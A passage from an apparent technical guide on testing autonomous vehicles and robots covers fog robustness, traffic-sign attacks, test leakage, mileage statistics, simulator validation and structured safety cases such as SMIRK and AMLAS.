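An assessor has to convert that number into a visibility in fog. An object at distance d keeps about e^(−3d/V) of its contrast in fog, where V is the visibility. If haze of 0.5 removes half the contrast, it corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres for a sign 80 metres away. At a visibility of 100 metres, that sign would keep only 9% of its contrast, far less than at the haze level where the model stopped meeting its target. Hawkins also wants the model to detect signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, and a haze test cannot show this unless people take it too.

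Tests with added haze are cheap and repeatable, and they give developers a clear limit to write into the operating conditions. But they change only one thing at a time, while a real foggy morning also brings wet roads, headlights and drops on the lens. Track tests, like those with the dummy, include these effects but allow only a few hundred runs.

### Mathematical guarantees

Formal verification aims to prove a property for every case within stated limits. For an image model, the usual property is that no change up to a certain size, such as any amount of haze up to 0.3, alters the answer for a given image. DeepCert, the tool in Hawkins's example, produces this kind of proof as well as test results. The proof covers only the images the tester supplies, not new photographs. If the model was already wrong about an image, the proof shows only that its answer stays wrong.

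Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, seek a guarantee for the whole loop of seeing and acting. They proceed in three steps:

1. They record runs of the system and estimate how often the vision model makes each size of error. Because the data are limited, they use a range for each probability instead of a single number.
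2. A program called a model checker works out the worst chance of an unsafe run that those ranges allow. Call it β.
3. They collect runs in a new environment and calculate the probability that its errors fall outside the ranges. Call it γ.

For example, if γ is 10% and β is 5%, the result is "with 90% confidence, at least 95% of runs in the new environment are safe". The confidence falls if the new environment differs from the old one, which is less misleading than a guarantee that stops applying without warning.

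So far the method works on small problems. The researchers tried it on an artificial route-following task and on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a simulated car rocks back and forth to climb a hill. The car's state is its position and speed, and the vision model estimates only the position. The method also assumes that the controller and the physics are known exactly. A street with 20 moving people has far more possible states, and nobody can model exactly how the people will move.

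### Altered signs

Researchers have shown since 2017 that printed stickers or posters can make a vision model miss a traffic sign or report one that isn't there. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented in February 2025, tested whether this works on cars that people can buy. The team tried 30 combinations of three published methods for hiding signs, two types of sign and four recent car models, and drove past each altered sign three times.

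The car read the sign correctly every time in 28 combinations. In the other two, both with the same car model, it missed a stop sign every time. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% against research models. However, the researchers ran each combination only three times, and an attack that works 60% of the time would fail all three runs in about 6% of such tests. They also drove at only 5 mph (8 km/h) in bright sunshine.

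Part of the explanation is that three of the four cars, once they had detected a sign, kept it in memory until they had driven past its position, even if the researchers removed the sign for 60 seconds. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to fool it at every moment of the approach. If an attack has a 95% chance of working at each of 20 independent moments, it hides the sign for the whole approach only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

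False signs are more dangerous when a car remembers the signs it detects, because it needs to detect a false one only once. An attack that works in just 5% of those moments succeeds 64% of the time. Consistent with this, a later study, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), reports 97% success in making two commercial systems display a false sign. Both studies judged success by what the car displayed, so they do not show how a car that obeys signs automatically would drive. Developers can reduce the danger by comparing each detected sign with a map, and testers should try both hiding signs and adding false ones.

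### How test results mislead

**Leakage** happens when the test set contains images that are nearly the same as the training images, which is common with video. If a car records 30 frames of each sign and a developer sets aside 20% of the frames at random for testing, almost every sign in the test set also appears in the training set, and the model can score well by remembering it. Developers should split the data by drive, site or person, so that a whole warehouse or a whole street is new to the model. They also need a fresh test set if they have looked at the failures on the old one and retrained until the model passed, because the old set has then become training data.

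Labels can share the model's errors if labellers save time by correcting boxes that the model has drawn. Suppose an image set contains 1,000 people, the model misses 50, and the labellers notice only 30 of those. The labels then contain 980 people, and the measured miss rate is 30 out of 980, or 3.1%, instead of 5%. If the labellers notice none, the measured miss rate is zero. An assessor can detect this problem by having someone label a sample of the images from scratch.

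A model may also change after its test. ISO/PAS 8800 covers retraining, including renewed validation and approval before the new version goes into use. Comparing total misses is not enough, because a new version that misses 150 people instead of 200 may still miss 60 whom the old version found, perhaps all of them kneeling. Changes to settings can also affect detection. In the test with cameras above pedestrians, the detector found 43% of people in one scene with images 1,280 pixels wide, but hardly anyone at its default of 640. The test results therefore no longer apply if a developer later shrinks the images to save computing time.

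Finally, a perception model's score may not predict the safety of the whole machine. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) calculates accident risk from assumed failure rates. In one case, the chance of an accident at a hazard is 1 in 1,000 if perception fails and 1 in a million if it works. If the model misses 1 hazard in 1,000, missed and detected hazards each add a risk of about one in a million. If it misses 1 in 100,000, about 99% of the risk comes from hazards that the car detected and then handled badly, so a better detector would hardly help. Developers have to measure those two accident rates on the whole machine, in simulation and on the road, because tests on labelled images don't measure them.

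## Testing the whole machine before release

Developers test the complete machine in stages. Later stages are more realistic, but each mile costs more and puts more people at risk.

### Five stages

| Stage | Self-driving car | Warehouse robot | Delivery robot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | New software runs on recorded drives | Runs on logs from the same building | Runs on recorded crossings | The recorded people can't react |
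| Simulation | Virtual streets and traffic | Virtual racks, loads and staff | Virtual crossings with signals and buses | Errors in the simulator |
| Closed site | Test track with soft dummies | Test hall, then empty aisles, with dummies standing, kneeling and lying | Closed crossing with a working signal | Few runs, all staged |
| Supervised operation | Trained driver at the wheel | Technician with a stop button | Attendant walking alongside | The supervisor prevents the failures |
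| Limited release | A few cars in a small area | One zone, one shift, low speed | A few routes with easy crossings | Too few miles to show rare events |

Replay uses real sensor data, so it is a good way to check whether new software misses someone the old version detected. But the recording doesn't respond to what the new software does. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes this problem in simulations of what a car would have done if its test driver had not taken over. If the simulated car slows down, the recorded car behind may drive straight through it, although a real driver would probably have slowed too.

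The choice of error score also matters. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared models' errors on recorded data with how well the same models then drove. In simulation, an error score weighted by the model's own uncertainty best predicted driving performance. In real driving, that score best predicted the share of successful runs, but a plain average of errors in the driving commands tracked the overall driving score more closely.

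Supervised operation exposes the machine to events that nobody scripted. Each time the supervisor takes over, though, developers have to simulate what would have happened otherwise, and that simulation has the same weaknesses as any other. Supervision can also change the result. Drivers notice a delivery robot more easily when an attendant is beside it, so accompanied crossings probably make the robot look safer than it is.

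Testing is easier in a warehouse than in a city because the operator controls the building and can test every aisle end. However, each site needs its own tests, and new ones after any change to the layout or routes. The 2019 accident with the pallet of tile followed such a change.

### Where scenarios come from

A scenario is a short sequence of events, such as a child running out from behind a parked van. Testers start with a general description and then fix the speeds, distances and lighting to get tests they can repeat.

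*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo builds its library of test scenarios. Engineers list combinations of road users, movements and road features, then remove those that cannot produce a conflict or fall outside the system's operating conditions. They check the list against national crash databases. Because police reports contain little detail about the seconds before a crash, they also use video of human crashes and near misses. They add conflicts that Waymo's own cars encounter on the road if the library lacks them.

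When Waymo prepared to expand from suburban Chandler, Arizona, to San Francisco and central Phoenix, its recorded drives there showed eight to nine times as many pedestrians as in Chandler. In San Francisco, groups of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as common. Engineers added scenarios such as a person breaking away from a crowd and a person jumping out of the back of a delivery truck.

Software can also generate scenarios, but the other road users have to behave like people. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) found that in real crashes the other driver usually brakes as the collision approaches. In scenarios from two earlier generators, that driver mostly sped up and hit the test car. Developers who tune a car on such scenarios may prepare it for behaviour that is rare on real roads.

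### Deciding what counts as a pass

Some crashes are unavoidable, so Waymo compares its software with a model of a human driver who is sober and always watching the road. Within each group of related scenarios, the software must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the model. Grouping prevents good results with cars from hiding poor results with cyclists. Waymo also picks scenarios of medium difficulty, because scenarios in which the model always crashes or never crashes cannot distinguish good drivers from bad ones.

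The model is demanding in that it tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best outcome, whereas a real driver has to choose one. It is lenient in that it starts from the speed and position that Waymo's car had already reached, the weakness Koopman pointed out after the Santa Monica crash. The method also leaves out later collisions caused by the car's own evasive move, such as a motorcyclist hitting it from behind.

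### From scenarios to a crash rate

Waymo's scenarios carry no weights for how often each occurs, so the share of tests passed is not a crash rate. To get one, testers need

crash rate = f₁ × p₁ + f₂ × p₂ + …

where f is how often a scenario occurs per million miles and p is the share of occurrences that end in a crash. The numbers below are invented, except that the dense city has eight times as many pedestrian conflicts, in line with Waymo's pedestrian counts.

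| Scenario | Occurrences per million miles, suburb | Share ending in a crash | Crashes per million miles, suburb | Crashes per million miles, dense city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out between parked cars | 10 | 1% | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Car cuts in | 100 | 0.05% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Driver runs a red light | 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The same software crashes 4.5 times as often in the dense city. An error in the estimated frequency of a scenario affects the estimated crash rate just as directly, and dangerous scenarios are rare, so their frequencies are hard to measure. Kusano's team instead measured precursors, such as the density of pedestrians, and assumed that conflicts increase in proportion to them.

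Testers also need to weight the cases within a scenario by how often each occurs in real traffic. Suppose fast scooters make up 10% of real scooter conflicts but half of the tests, and the car hits 20% of the fast scooters and 1% of the slow ones. It crashes in 10.5% of the tests, but the weighted crash rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%.

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a separate method, simulated deployment, which combines real driving with simulation to estimate how often Waymo's cars would have crashed in a given area without a human driver. Ordinary driving shows how often different events occur, but it includes few examples of the worst ones.

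### Replaying real fatal crashes

Waymo has also tested its software in simulations of real fatal crashes. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) covers every fatal crash in Chandler from 2008 to 2017, except those outside the software's operating conditions. Researchers reconstructed these 72 crashes and put the simulated Waymo car in the place of each vehicle in turn, which gave 91 simulations.

| Role of the Waymo car | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash made less severe | No change |
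|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle that started the conflict | 52 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Vehicle that had to respond | 39 | 82% | 10% | 8% |

In every unchanged case, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. The first row is less surprising, since software that obeys speed limits and red lights will not start a crash by breaking them. The second row can be compared with Waymo's model of an attentive human, which Kusano's team reports prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk when it took the responding role in reconstructed fatal crashes. The two percentages measure different things, but they suggest much of the benefit comes from paying attention.

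Only 20 of the simulations included a pedestrian or cyclist. The car avoided the crash or made it less severe in all 20, but a car that failed in one case out of eight would still pass 20 in a row about 7% of the time. The study also includes only crashes that human drivers had, so it cannot reveal crashes that software causes and people would avoid, such as when Cruise's car stopped and then dragged a woman. The simulations used synthetic sensor data, so the results also depend on how closely that data matches what real sensors would have recorded.

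### How far to trust simulated sensors

Reconstruction software builds a three-dimensional scene from a recorded drive and renders it from new angles when the simulated car leaves the original path. Generative world models, which developers adopted widely in 2025 and 2026, are trained on driving video and generate each new image from earlier images and the car's latest movement. They can simulate events that nobody has recorded, but those simulations can't be checked against a recording.

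Many developers report how realistic their generated video looks, often as a Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which compares the statistics of generated and real video. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) gives such scores for 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each, or about 50 minutes in total. Xiaomi also tests its own driving software on the generated video. A good FVD does not show that the scene changes correctly when the car steers or brakes.

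Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, propose five levels that a world model should pass in order:

- **L0:** The video looks realistic and stays stable.
- **L1:** Different driving actions produce different videos.
- **L2:** The developer states the conditions and length of run for which the model is valid, and the model rejects anything outside them.
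- **L3:** Testers can tell whether a failure came from the simulator or from the driving software.
- **L4:** Results in simulation match results in reality, within the stated conditions.

They tested two driving models, Vista and Epona, on parts of the first three levels. The model with the better-looking video followed driving actions less well. Such models probably struggle partly because their training video comes mostly from ordinary human driving, which contains few emergency swerves, so they have little basis for predicting what a swerve would look like. The ladder is a proposal, and its creators have not yet shown that the levels are complete or in the right order.

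Other work measures the gap by its effect on driving. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) gave a planner real images and the simulator's version of the same images. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and the go-or-stop decisions matched on 99.0% of frames. That is close, but the planner makes a new plan every 0.53 seconds, so a 1% disagreement rate would mean about 68 disagreements an hour. These would matter a great deal if they clustered around pedestrians. The comparison also needs real images, which don't exist for the crashes that testers most want to simulate.

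*Sim2Val* (2025) compares whole real drives with simulated reconstructions of them. The correlation between the two exceeded 0.9 for both driving measures tested, one of which was the closest distance the car came to something else. A strong correlation lets testers use a large simulated sample to correct an estimate from a small real one. Suppose the closest distance averages 3.0 metres in the real drives, 2.8 metres in simulations of those drives, and 2.6 metres across a much larger simulated set. The real drives were apparently easier than average, which raised their result by 0.2 metres, so the corrected estimate is about 2.8 metres. At intersections, 138 real drives paired with simulations gave the same precision as 807 real drives alone.

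Waymo checks its simulator on a test track before each new driverless launch. It repeats about 70 scenarios with soft dummies, using the software it plans to release, and requires at least as many collisions in simulation as on the track. Overcounting collisions is safer than undercounting them, but equal totals can hide mismatches if the simulated car crashes in one scenario and the real car in another. The check also covers only pedestrians and cyclists, because hitting a real car at speed would be too dangerous. Random variation in the simulator is a smaller problem. When Waymo ran the same software about ten times, the collision score usually changed by no more than 1.5%.

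Comparing two simulators provides weaker evidence. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) runs one driving model in a generated world and in a reconstructed one, with everything else fixed. This isolates the effect of the simulated sensors, but both simulators could be wrong in the same way. Simulation is more reliable for measuring the effect of one change. *Fail2Drive* (2026) pairs each unfamiliar route with a familiar one in the same place with the same traffic, and does not claim that its scores carry over to real roads.

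### The mileage problem

Developers could avoid all these doubts by driving real miles until the crash rate is clear. For deaths, this takes too long. If a fleet's true death rate is r per mile, the probability of no deaths in n miles is e^(−rn). A rate is too high to be plausible, at 95% confidence, if it would give a clean record less than 5% of the time:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n.

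NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives a US rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that self-driving vehicles match this rate takes 3 / (1.10 × 10⁻⁸), or about 273 million, miles without a death. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) gives a US rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the distance to 294 million miles. The right benchmark also depends on where the vehicles drive. Arizona's 2025 rate of 1.50 requires 200 million miles, and Massachusetts's rate of 0.57 requires 526 million.

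*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, is the best-known version of this argument. Using a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles. Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes far longer than showing that it is no worse.

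| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the fleet needs to drive 431 million miles; with two, the figures rise to 6.3 and 573 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and others for using a bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate for small counts, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The criticism affects RAND's larger figures more than the 275 million, which does not use that approximation.

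Fleets are now much larger than in 2016. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the vehicle. That is almost exactly the distance in the formula, but the formula applies only if no crash involving the cars killed anyone and the software never changed.

The software keeps changing, and a strict count of miles starts again from zero with each version. Waymo drove about 100 million of those miles in the first half of 2026, or roughly 17 million a month. If it released a major update every six weeks, each version would cover about 25 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on that version's death rate would be 12 per 100 million miles, 11 times the human rate, so no version would qualify.

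### Counting less severe events

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths on US roads, so a fleet can measure its injury rate in a few million miles. Developers can then estimate the death rate by assuming a fixed ratio between the two. That assumption may not hold for a machine that fails differently from a person. Suppose a fleet has 40 injuries per 100 million miles, about half the human rate, but one injured person in 20 dies because, in its rare failures, it hits pedestrians without braking. The fleet would cause 2 deaths per 100 million miles, almost twice the human rate.

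Minor events can also reflect other drivers' behavior more than the software's. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* reports two crashes serious enough for a federal crash database and 18 minor contacts. In more than half of these events, a human driver hit a stationary Waymo car. No one was injured, but zero injuries in a million miles still gives an upper bound of 3 injuries per million miles. The human rate is 0.77, so the record could not yet show that the cars were as safe as human drivers.

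Better predictors weight each event by how badly it could have ended. In its scenario tests, Waymo estimates the chance of serious injury from the speed and angle of impact, and a developer can also add up those chances over real crashes. The human crash rates used for comparison need the same detail. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) break down human crash rates in four states by severity, crash type, and freeway or surface street.

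### Running faster than real time

Testers can run many simulations in parallel and fill them with dangerous scenarios instead of empty roads. If they make a dangerous event 1,000 times as common as in reality, they divide its contribution to the estimated crash rate by 1,000 afterwards. This greatly reduces the computing needed, but the estimate leaves out any event that nobody thought to simulate.

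Generating video is still slow. *ZYT-World* (2026) produces 4 images a second for seven cameras on two graphics processors. Simulating 273 million miles at 25 mph takes 10.9 million hours of driving. For that, 10,000 such pairs would need about 45 days if the car's software used 4 images a second, or 11 months if it used 30.

More simulated miles reduce random error but not errors in the simulator. Suppose a car's true rate is 1 death per 100 million miles, and the simulator reproduces the causes of only 60% of those deaths. Ten billion simulated miles would give about 60 deaths and a narrow confidence interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.75 deaths per 100 million miles, which excludes the true rate.

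The *Sim2Val* correction partly addresses this problem by tying simulation to real drives. A sixfold reduction from 273 million miles would leave about 46 million. But the correlation behind that reduction comes from measures of ordinary driving, such as the distance to other objects. Measuring it for deaths would require enough deaths to compare.

### Carrying evidence over from earlier versions

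Restarting the safety evidence from zero with each release ignores that most of the software is usually unchanged. Insurers face the same difficulty when they set a price for a new version or city. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) treats each software release as a point where the risk changes, but uses evidence from other versions and cities to estimate the risk for each one. Its data cover 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four urban areas.

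The model estimates each city's crash rate as a weighted average of the city's own record and the average of all the cities. The weight on a city's own record ranged from 0.12 to 0.46. If a city with a weight of 0.46 has 4 crashes per million miles and the average is 6, the estimate is about 5. This method predicted crashes much better than treating each city separately. But the crashes were of all severities, so the result does not show that evidence about deaths carries over between cities equally well.

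Borrowing evidence from earlier versions also assumes that the new version resembles them. For example, flights made before the lidar update to Amazon's MK30 drones could not have revealed the problem that the update caused in rain. Before counting miles from an old version, an assessor should ask for both versions' results on the same scenarios and an explanation of every case that got worse. Even then, the comparison will miss a change that matters only in situations the scenarios don't cover.

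### Setting the size of each release

No stage of testing can prove the death rate in advance, but a developer can limit the harm from an undiscovered problem by expanding the release gradually. If simulation and supervised driving support an upper bound of 3 injuries per million miles, a first release of 100,000 miles should cause at most 0.3 injuries on average. A clean record then supports a larger second release, provided the software and operating conditions stay the same.

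The developer should also set a stopping rule before the release. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, a fleet would have about 3.9 in 5 million miles. It would have eight or more only about 4% of the time, so eight is a reasonable point at which to stop and investigate. A death, or a failure that could easily have caused one, should stop the release whatever the count.

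The same arithmetic sets a more achievable target for delivery robots if developers count crossings instead of miles. To show that a robot enters a crossing wrongly less than once in 100,000 attempts, they need about 300,000 crossings without a failure. A fleet of 2,000 robots making 20 crossings a day each would reach that total in eight days, though most of those crossings would be easy ones in daylight. Starship's record at the Tallinn junction, one known failure in about 4,000 crossings, supports only an upper bound of about 1 in 840 on the failure rate.

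Warehouse operators can stage the events they need to test. If workers use dummies to stage 300 encounters at blind aisle ends and the robot stops in time in all of them, its failure rate in such encounters is below 1% at 95% confidence. That is far too weak a guarantee to rely on alone, since a busy robot might have 300 such encounters in a week. The certified scanner has to provide the rest of the protection. Its failure rate is calculated from data on its components, which the manufacturer can collect without putting anyone in front of a robot.

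## Writing the safety case

A safety case explains how test results, hazard lists and sensor certificates fit together to justify releasing a machine. Without that explanation, they don't justify release. Developers should start writing the safety case while they design the machine, so they can see which claims lack evidence and which tests they still have to run.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

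A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the robot stops before it touches a person standing in the dock area". Evidence is a result or document that establishes a fact, such as a table of measured stopping distances. An argument connects the two. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a rule that links a claim to what we know or assume. Writers split a large claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly.

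A safety case also needs context, the setting in which its claims hold, and assumptions, which its writers accept without proof. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard way to draw safety cases, uses a different shape for each kind of part.

| Part | Name and shape in GSN | Example for a dock robot |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal, a rectangle | The robot stops before it touches a person standing in the dock area |
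| Argument | Strategy, a parallelogram | Show that the scanner detects the person, then that the brakes act in time |
| Evidence | Solution, a circle | Measured stopping distances with a full load; the scanner's certificate |
| Context | Context, a rectangle with rounded ends | The dock area only, at up to 1.5 metres per second |
| Assumption | Assumption, an oval marked A | The person does not walk towards the robot |

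Arrows with solid heads lead from a claim to its support, and arrows with hollow heads lead to its context and assumptions. A small diamond under a claim marks support that the writers have yet to add. The drawing makes it easier to trace the effect of a change. If the warehouse starts sending workers with carts towards the robot, the assumption in the last row fails, and so does the claim that depends on it, even though the test results have not changed.

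*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) notes that safety arguments are usually inductive, meaning the evidence makes the claim more likely without proving it. A reader therefore has to judge whether there is enough evidence as well as whether the logic holds.

### SMIRK, a complete public case

SMIRK is a research demonstrator that brakes for pedestrians and runs only in a simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code, its images and the full safety case for its trained models, so readers can check each step. They warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

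The operating conditions are narrow. The car has clean sensors and drives at up to 70 km/h on a clearly marked single-lane country road, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

When radar detects an object that the car would reach within four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a trained detector, which decides whether the object is a pedestrian. A second trained model, the anomaly detector, rejects objects that look unlike the training data, and simple rules reject impossible results such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the object passes these checks, the car brakes with full force. At 70 km/h, braking starts about 78 metres from the pedestrian, although the car needs only 27 metres to stop at 7 metres per second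 squared. Braking so early would be dangerous with a vehicle close behind, so the safety of the design depends on excluding other traffic.

The hazard analysis found that the car could miss a pedestrian or brake when nothing was in the way. The team rated the first hazard as very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can brake, and the second as severe and almost uncontrollable. It then derived two safety requirements for the machine-learning component and set measurable limits for them. The component must identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports an object less than four seconds away, and it must reject objects that do not resemble the training data.

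The simulator generated all the images. Eight virtual people moved through 616 scenarios each, and five simple shapes, such as a cone, crossed the road in 20 scenarios each, while the car stood still. The developers trained the detector on three of the people and one shape, and tested it on two other people and two other shapes. Engineers from a different company then ran the final verification on 208,884 images of a businesswoman, a child, a male road worker and the remaining two shapes.

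| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images within 80 m in which it finds the pedestrian | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images within 50 m in which it misses the pedestrian | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 1,000 images within 80 m | At most 1 | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

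The percentages in the first two rows are shares of all images, including those without a pedestrian. The complete system found the pedestrian in 98% of the images that show one within 80 metres.

Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets every requirement, but the result in the last row fails one of them. They require that in 99% of runs of five images the system misses the pedestrian at most once, so no more than 1% of runs can be worse. The measured figure is 2.3%, which passes only because their results tables use a limit of 3%.

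The anomaly detector caused most of these misses. Within 80 metres it cut false detections from 330 to 23, but it raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. All the additional misses were within 50 metres, where the car has the least room to stop, and 92% of them involved the road worker. Nobody in the training images wore work clothes, so the anomaly detector probably treated the worker as unfamiliar. Once the system has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it for the rest of the approach, which makes such an error worse. The published case includes the figures for each group of pedestrians, but the road worker isn't in its log of known errors.

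The team also ran the whole system in 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with shapes, then repeated them with speeds and distances varied randomly by up to 10%. The car braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes. Even if the 50 pedestrian runs were a random sample of the operating conditions, they would rule out only failure rates above about 6%.

In two of the original 25 scenarios, the car still hit the pedestrian. In one, it slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before impact, decelerating at roughly 4 metres per second squared. In the other, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hit them at 15.99. The same deceleration would have cut the impact speed to about 11 metres per second. The safety case does not explain why the car braked so weakly when the system had detected the pedestrian immediately.

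As an indented list, the argument runs as follows:

- Claim: the pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements within the operating conditions.
  - Context: descriptions of the road, the system and the component.
  - Assumption: the hazard analysis produced the right safety requirements.
  - Argument: show that the team developed the component properly, then that it works in the car.
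    - Claim: the requirements for the trained models capture both hazards.
      - Evidence: a formal inspection by engineers from the partner organisations.
    - Claim: the images are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate.
      - Evidence: the scripts that generated them, an inspection and automated checks.
    - Claim: the team trained a suitable model.
      - Evidence: the development log and tests on 139,526 images.
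    - Claim: the model meets its requirements on images that its developers never used.
      - Evidence: the separate engineers' results on 208,884 images.
    - Claim: the requirements still hold once the model is in the car.
      - Evidence: the simulated scenarios.
      - Claim: errors that the team predicted will not cause harm.
        - Evidence: the log of known errors and the anomaly detector.

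The anomaly detector supports the last claim, so its tendency to reject the road worker weakens that part of the argument. The case has other gaps. The detector missed 22% of pedestrians whose outline touched the edge of the image. The team switched the anomaly detector off for objects closer than 10 metres because its results at that range were unreliable. When the system rejects an object, it leaves the braking to the driver, but the case has no evidence about how quickly drivers react.

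### The six stages of AMLAS

Borg and colleagues followed Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method from the University of York. At the end of each of its six stages, developers write one part of the safety argument by filling in a template. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the stages with the same stop-sign detector that Hawkins used for ISO/PAS 8800.

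| Stage | What it must produce | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, with a description of the vehicle and its surroundings | Find signs in 95% of frames within 80 m; report a sign that isn't there in under 1% of frames; place signs within 1.2 m |
| 2. Requirements | Targets for performance and robustness, and a check that they match stage 1 | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 in the listed rain, fog, glare and light |
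| 3. Data | Data requirements and their justification, three separate datasets, and a log of how the team made them | Each box contains the whole sign; every type of sign has equal numbers |
| 4. Learning | The model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | Start from a network built for a truck; choose the best trade-off between missed and false signs |
| 5. Verification | Independent results on difficult data, with any formal proofs | Find the level of fog at which the model fails |
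| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions about the hardware, integration tests and a plan for monitoring | Repeat the tests after compressing the model for the car's computer |

In stage 1, the developers turn a risk on the road into a target for the model. They decide how many missed stop signs are acceptable per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparing the car with a careful human driver, and divide by the number of signs the car will meet in that distance. If one miss in 100,000 miles is acceptable and the car meets 500 signs every 1,000 miles, it may miss one sign in 50,000. The developers then work out in how many frames the model must detect a sign for the car to stop in time.

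The safety case needs a separate argument for moving from requirements about signs to requirements about individual video frames. At 30 frames a second, a false-detection limit of 1% per frame would let the model detect a nonexistent stop sign about every three seconds. The car would be unusable unless later software discarded isolated detections, so the case needs claims about both the model and that software.

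Stage 6 covers changes developers make after testing. A car's computer may need a compressed version of the model that stores each number less precisely. The compressed model can perform worse than the one the developers verified, so they have to repeat the verification on the car's hardware.

AMLAS covers only the trained component, so the rest of the vehicle needs other methods. It also assumes that the system's hazard analysis is correct. Paterson and colleagues designed it mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, and they list open questions that affect every stage, including how to set precise targets and how to justify the choice of data.

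### How UL 4600, ISO/TS 5083 and ISO/PAS 8800 fit together

Three newer documents, UL 4600, ISO/TS 5083 and ISO/PAS 8800, set out what a developer of automated vehicles has to argue. Mudunuri and colleagues treat the first two as complementary, and Hawkins's British example shows where ISO/PAS 8800 fits in with them.

| Document | Subject | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | The safety case for the whole autonomous product | Claims, arguments and evidence that cover the vehicle, the infrastructure, the company's processes and its safety culture |
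| ISO/TS 5083 | The design and testing of an automated driving system | Criteria for acceptable risk, several layers of verification, cybersecurity and monitoring after release |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The trained models and other AI inside a road vehicle | Traceable AI safety requirements, a managed life cycle for data, verification, and a list of known weaknesses |

UL 4600 works largely as a set of prompts, which Wagner and Carlan summarise as "Have you considered this?" A developer might answer that its cars never meet trams because there are none in its operating areas, and that answer becomes part of the safety case's context. UL 4600 also stresses that developers must analyse how each change to the system affects the safety case. It sets no maximum crash rate, so developers have to choose and defend one.

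The stop-sign requirement shows how the documents connect. Developers analyse the whole vehicle under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to set the number of signs the car may miss. They pass this limit to the AI component, and under ISO/PAS 8800 they must trace each AI safety requirement back to its source. They must also tell the vehicle team the conditions in which the component falls short. If the detector works only up to a certain density of fog, Hawkins suggests renegotiating the requirement so that the system only has to operate up to that density. The vehicle team then writes the fog limit into the operating conditions, which form the context of the UL 4600 case. It checks that the cars stay within the limit using the monitoring that ISO/TS 5083 calls for.

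A developer can complete the safety document for the AI system and still leave a gap between it and the one for the vehicle. For example, the AI team may record a limit on using the vision system in fog that the vehicle team never turns into a driving rule. An assessor should pick a few weaknesses from the AI team's list and ask which part of the vehicle handles each one.

### What companies publish

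Companies publish the outlines of their safety cases but keep most of the evidence private. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, released its outline in 2021. The top claim is that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicles drive proficiently, stay safe when something fails, keep improving, cope with misuse and unavoidable events, and come from a trustworthy company. Aurora announced that it had completed its case before its first driverless deliveries in Texas in 2025.

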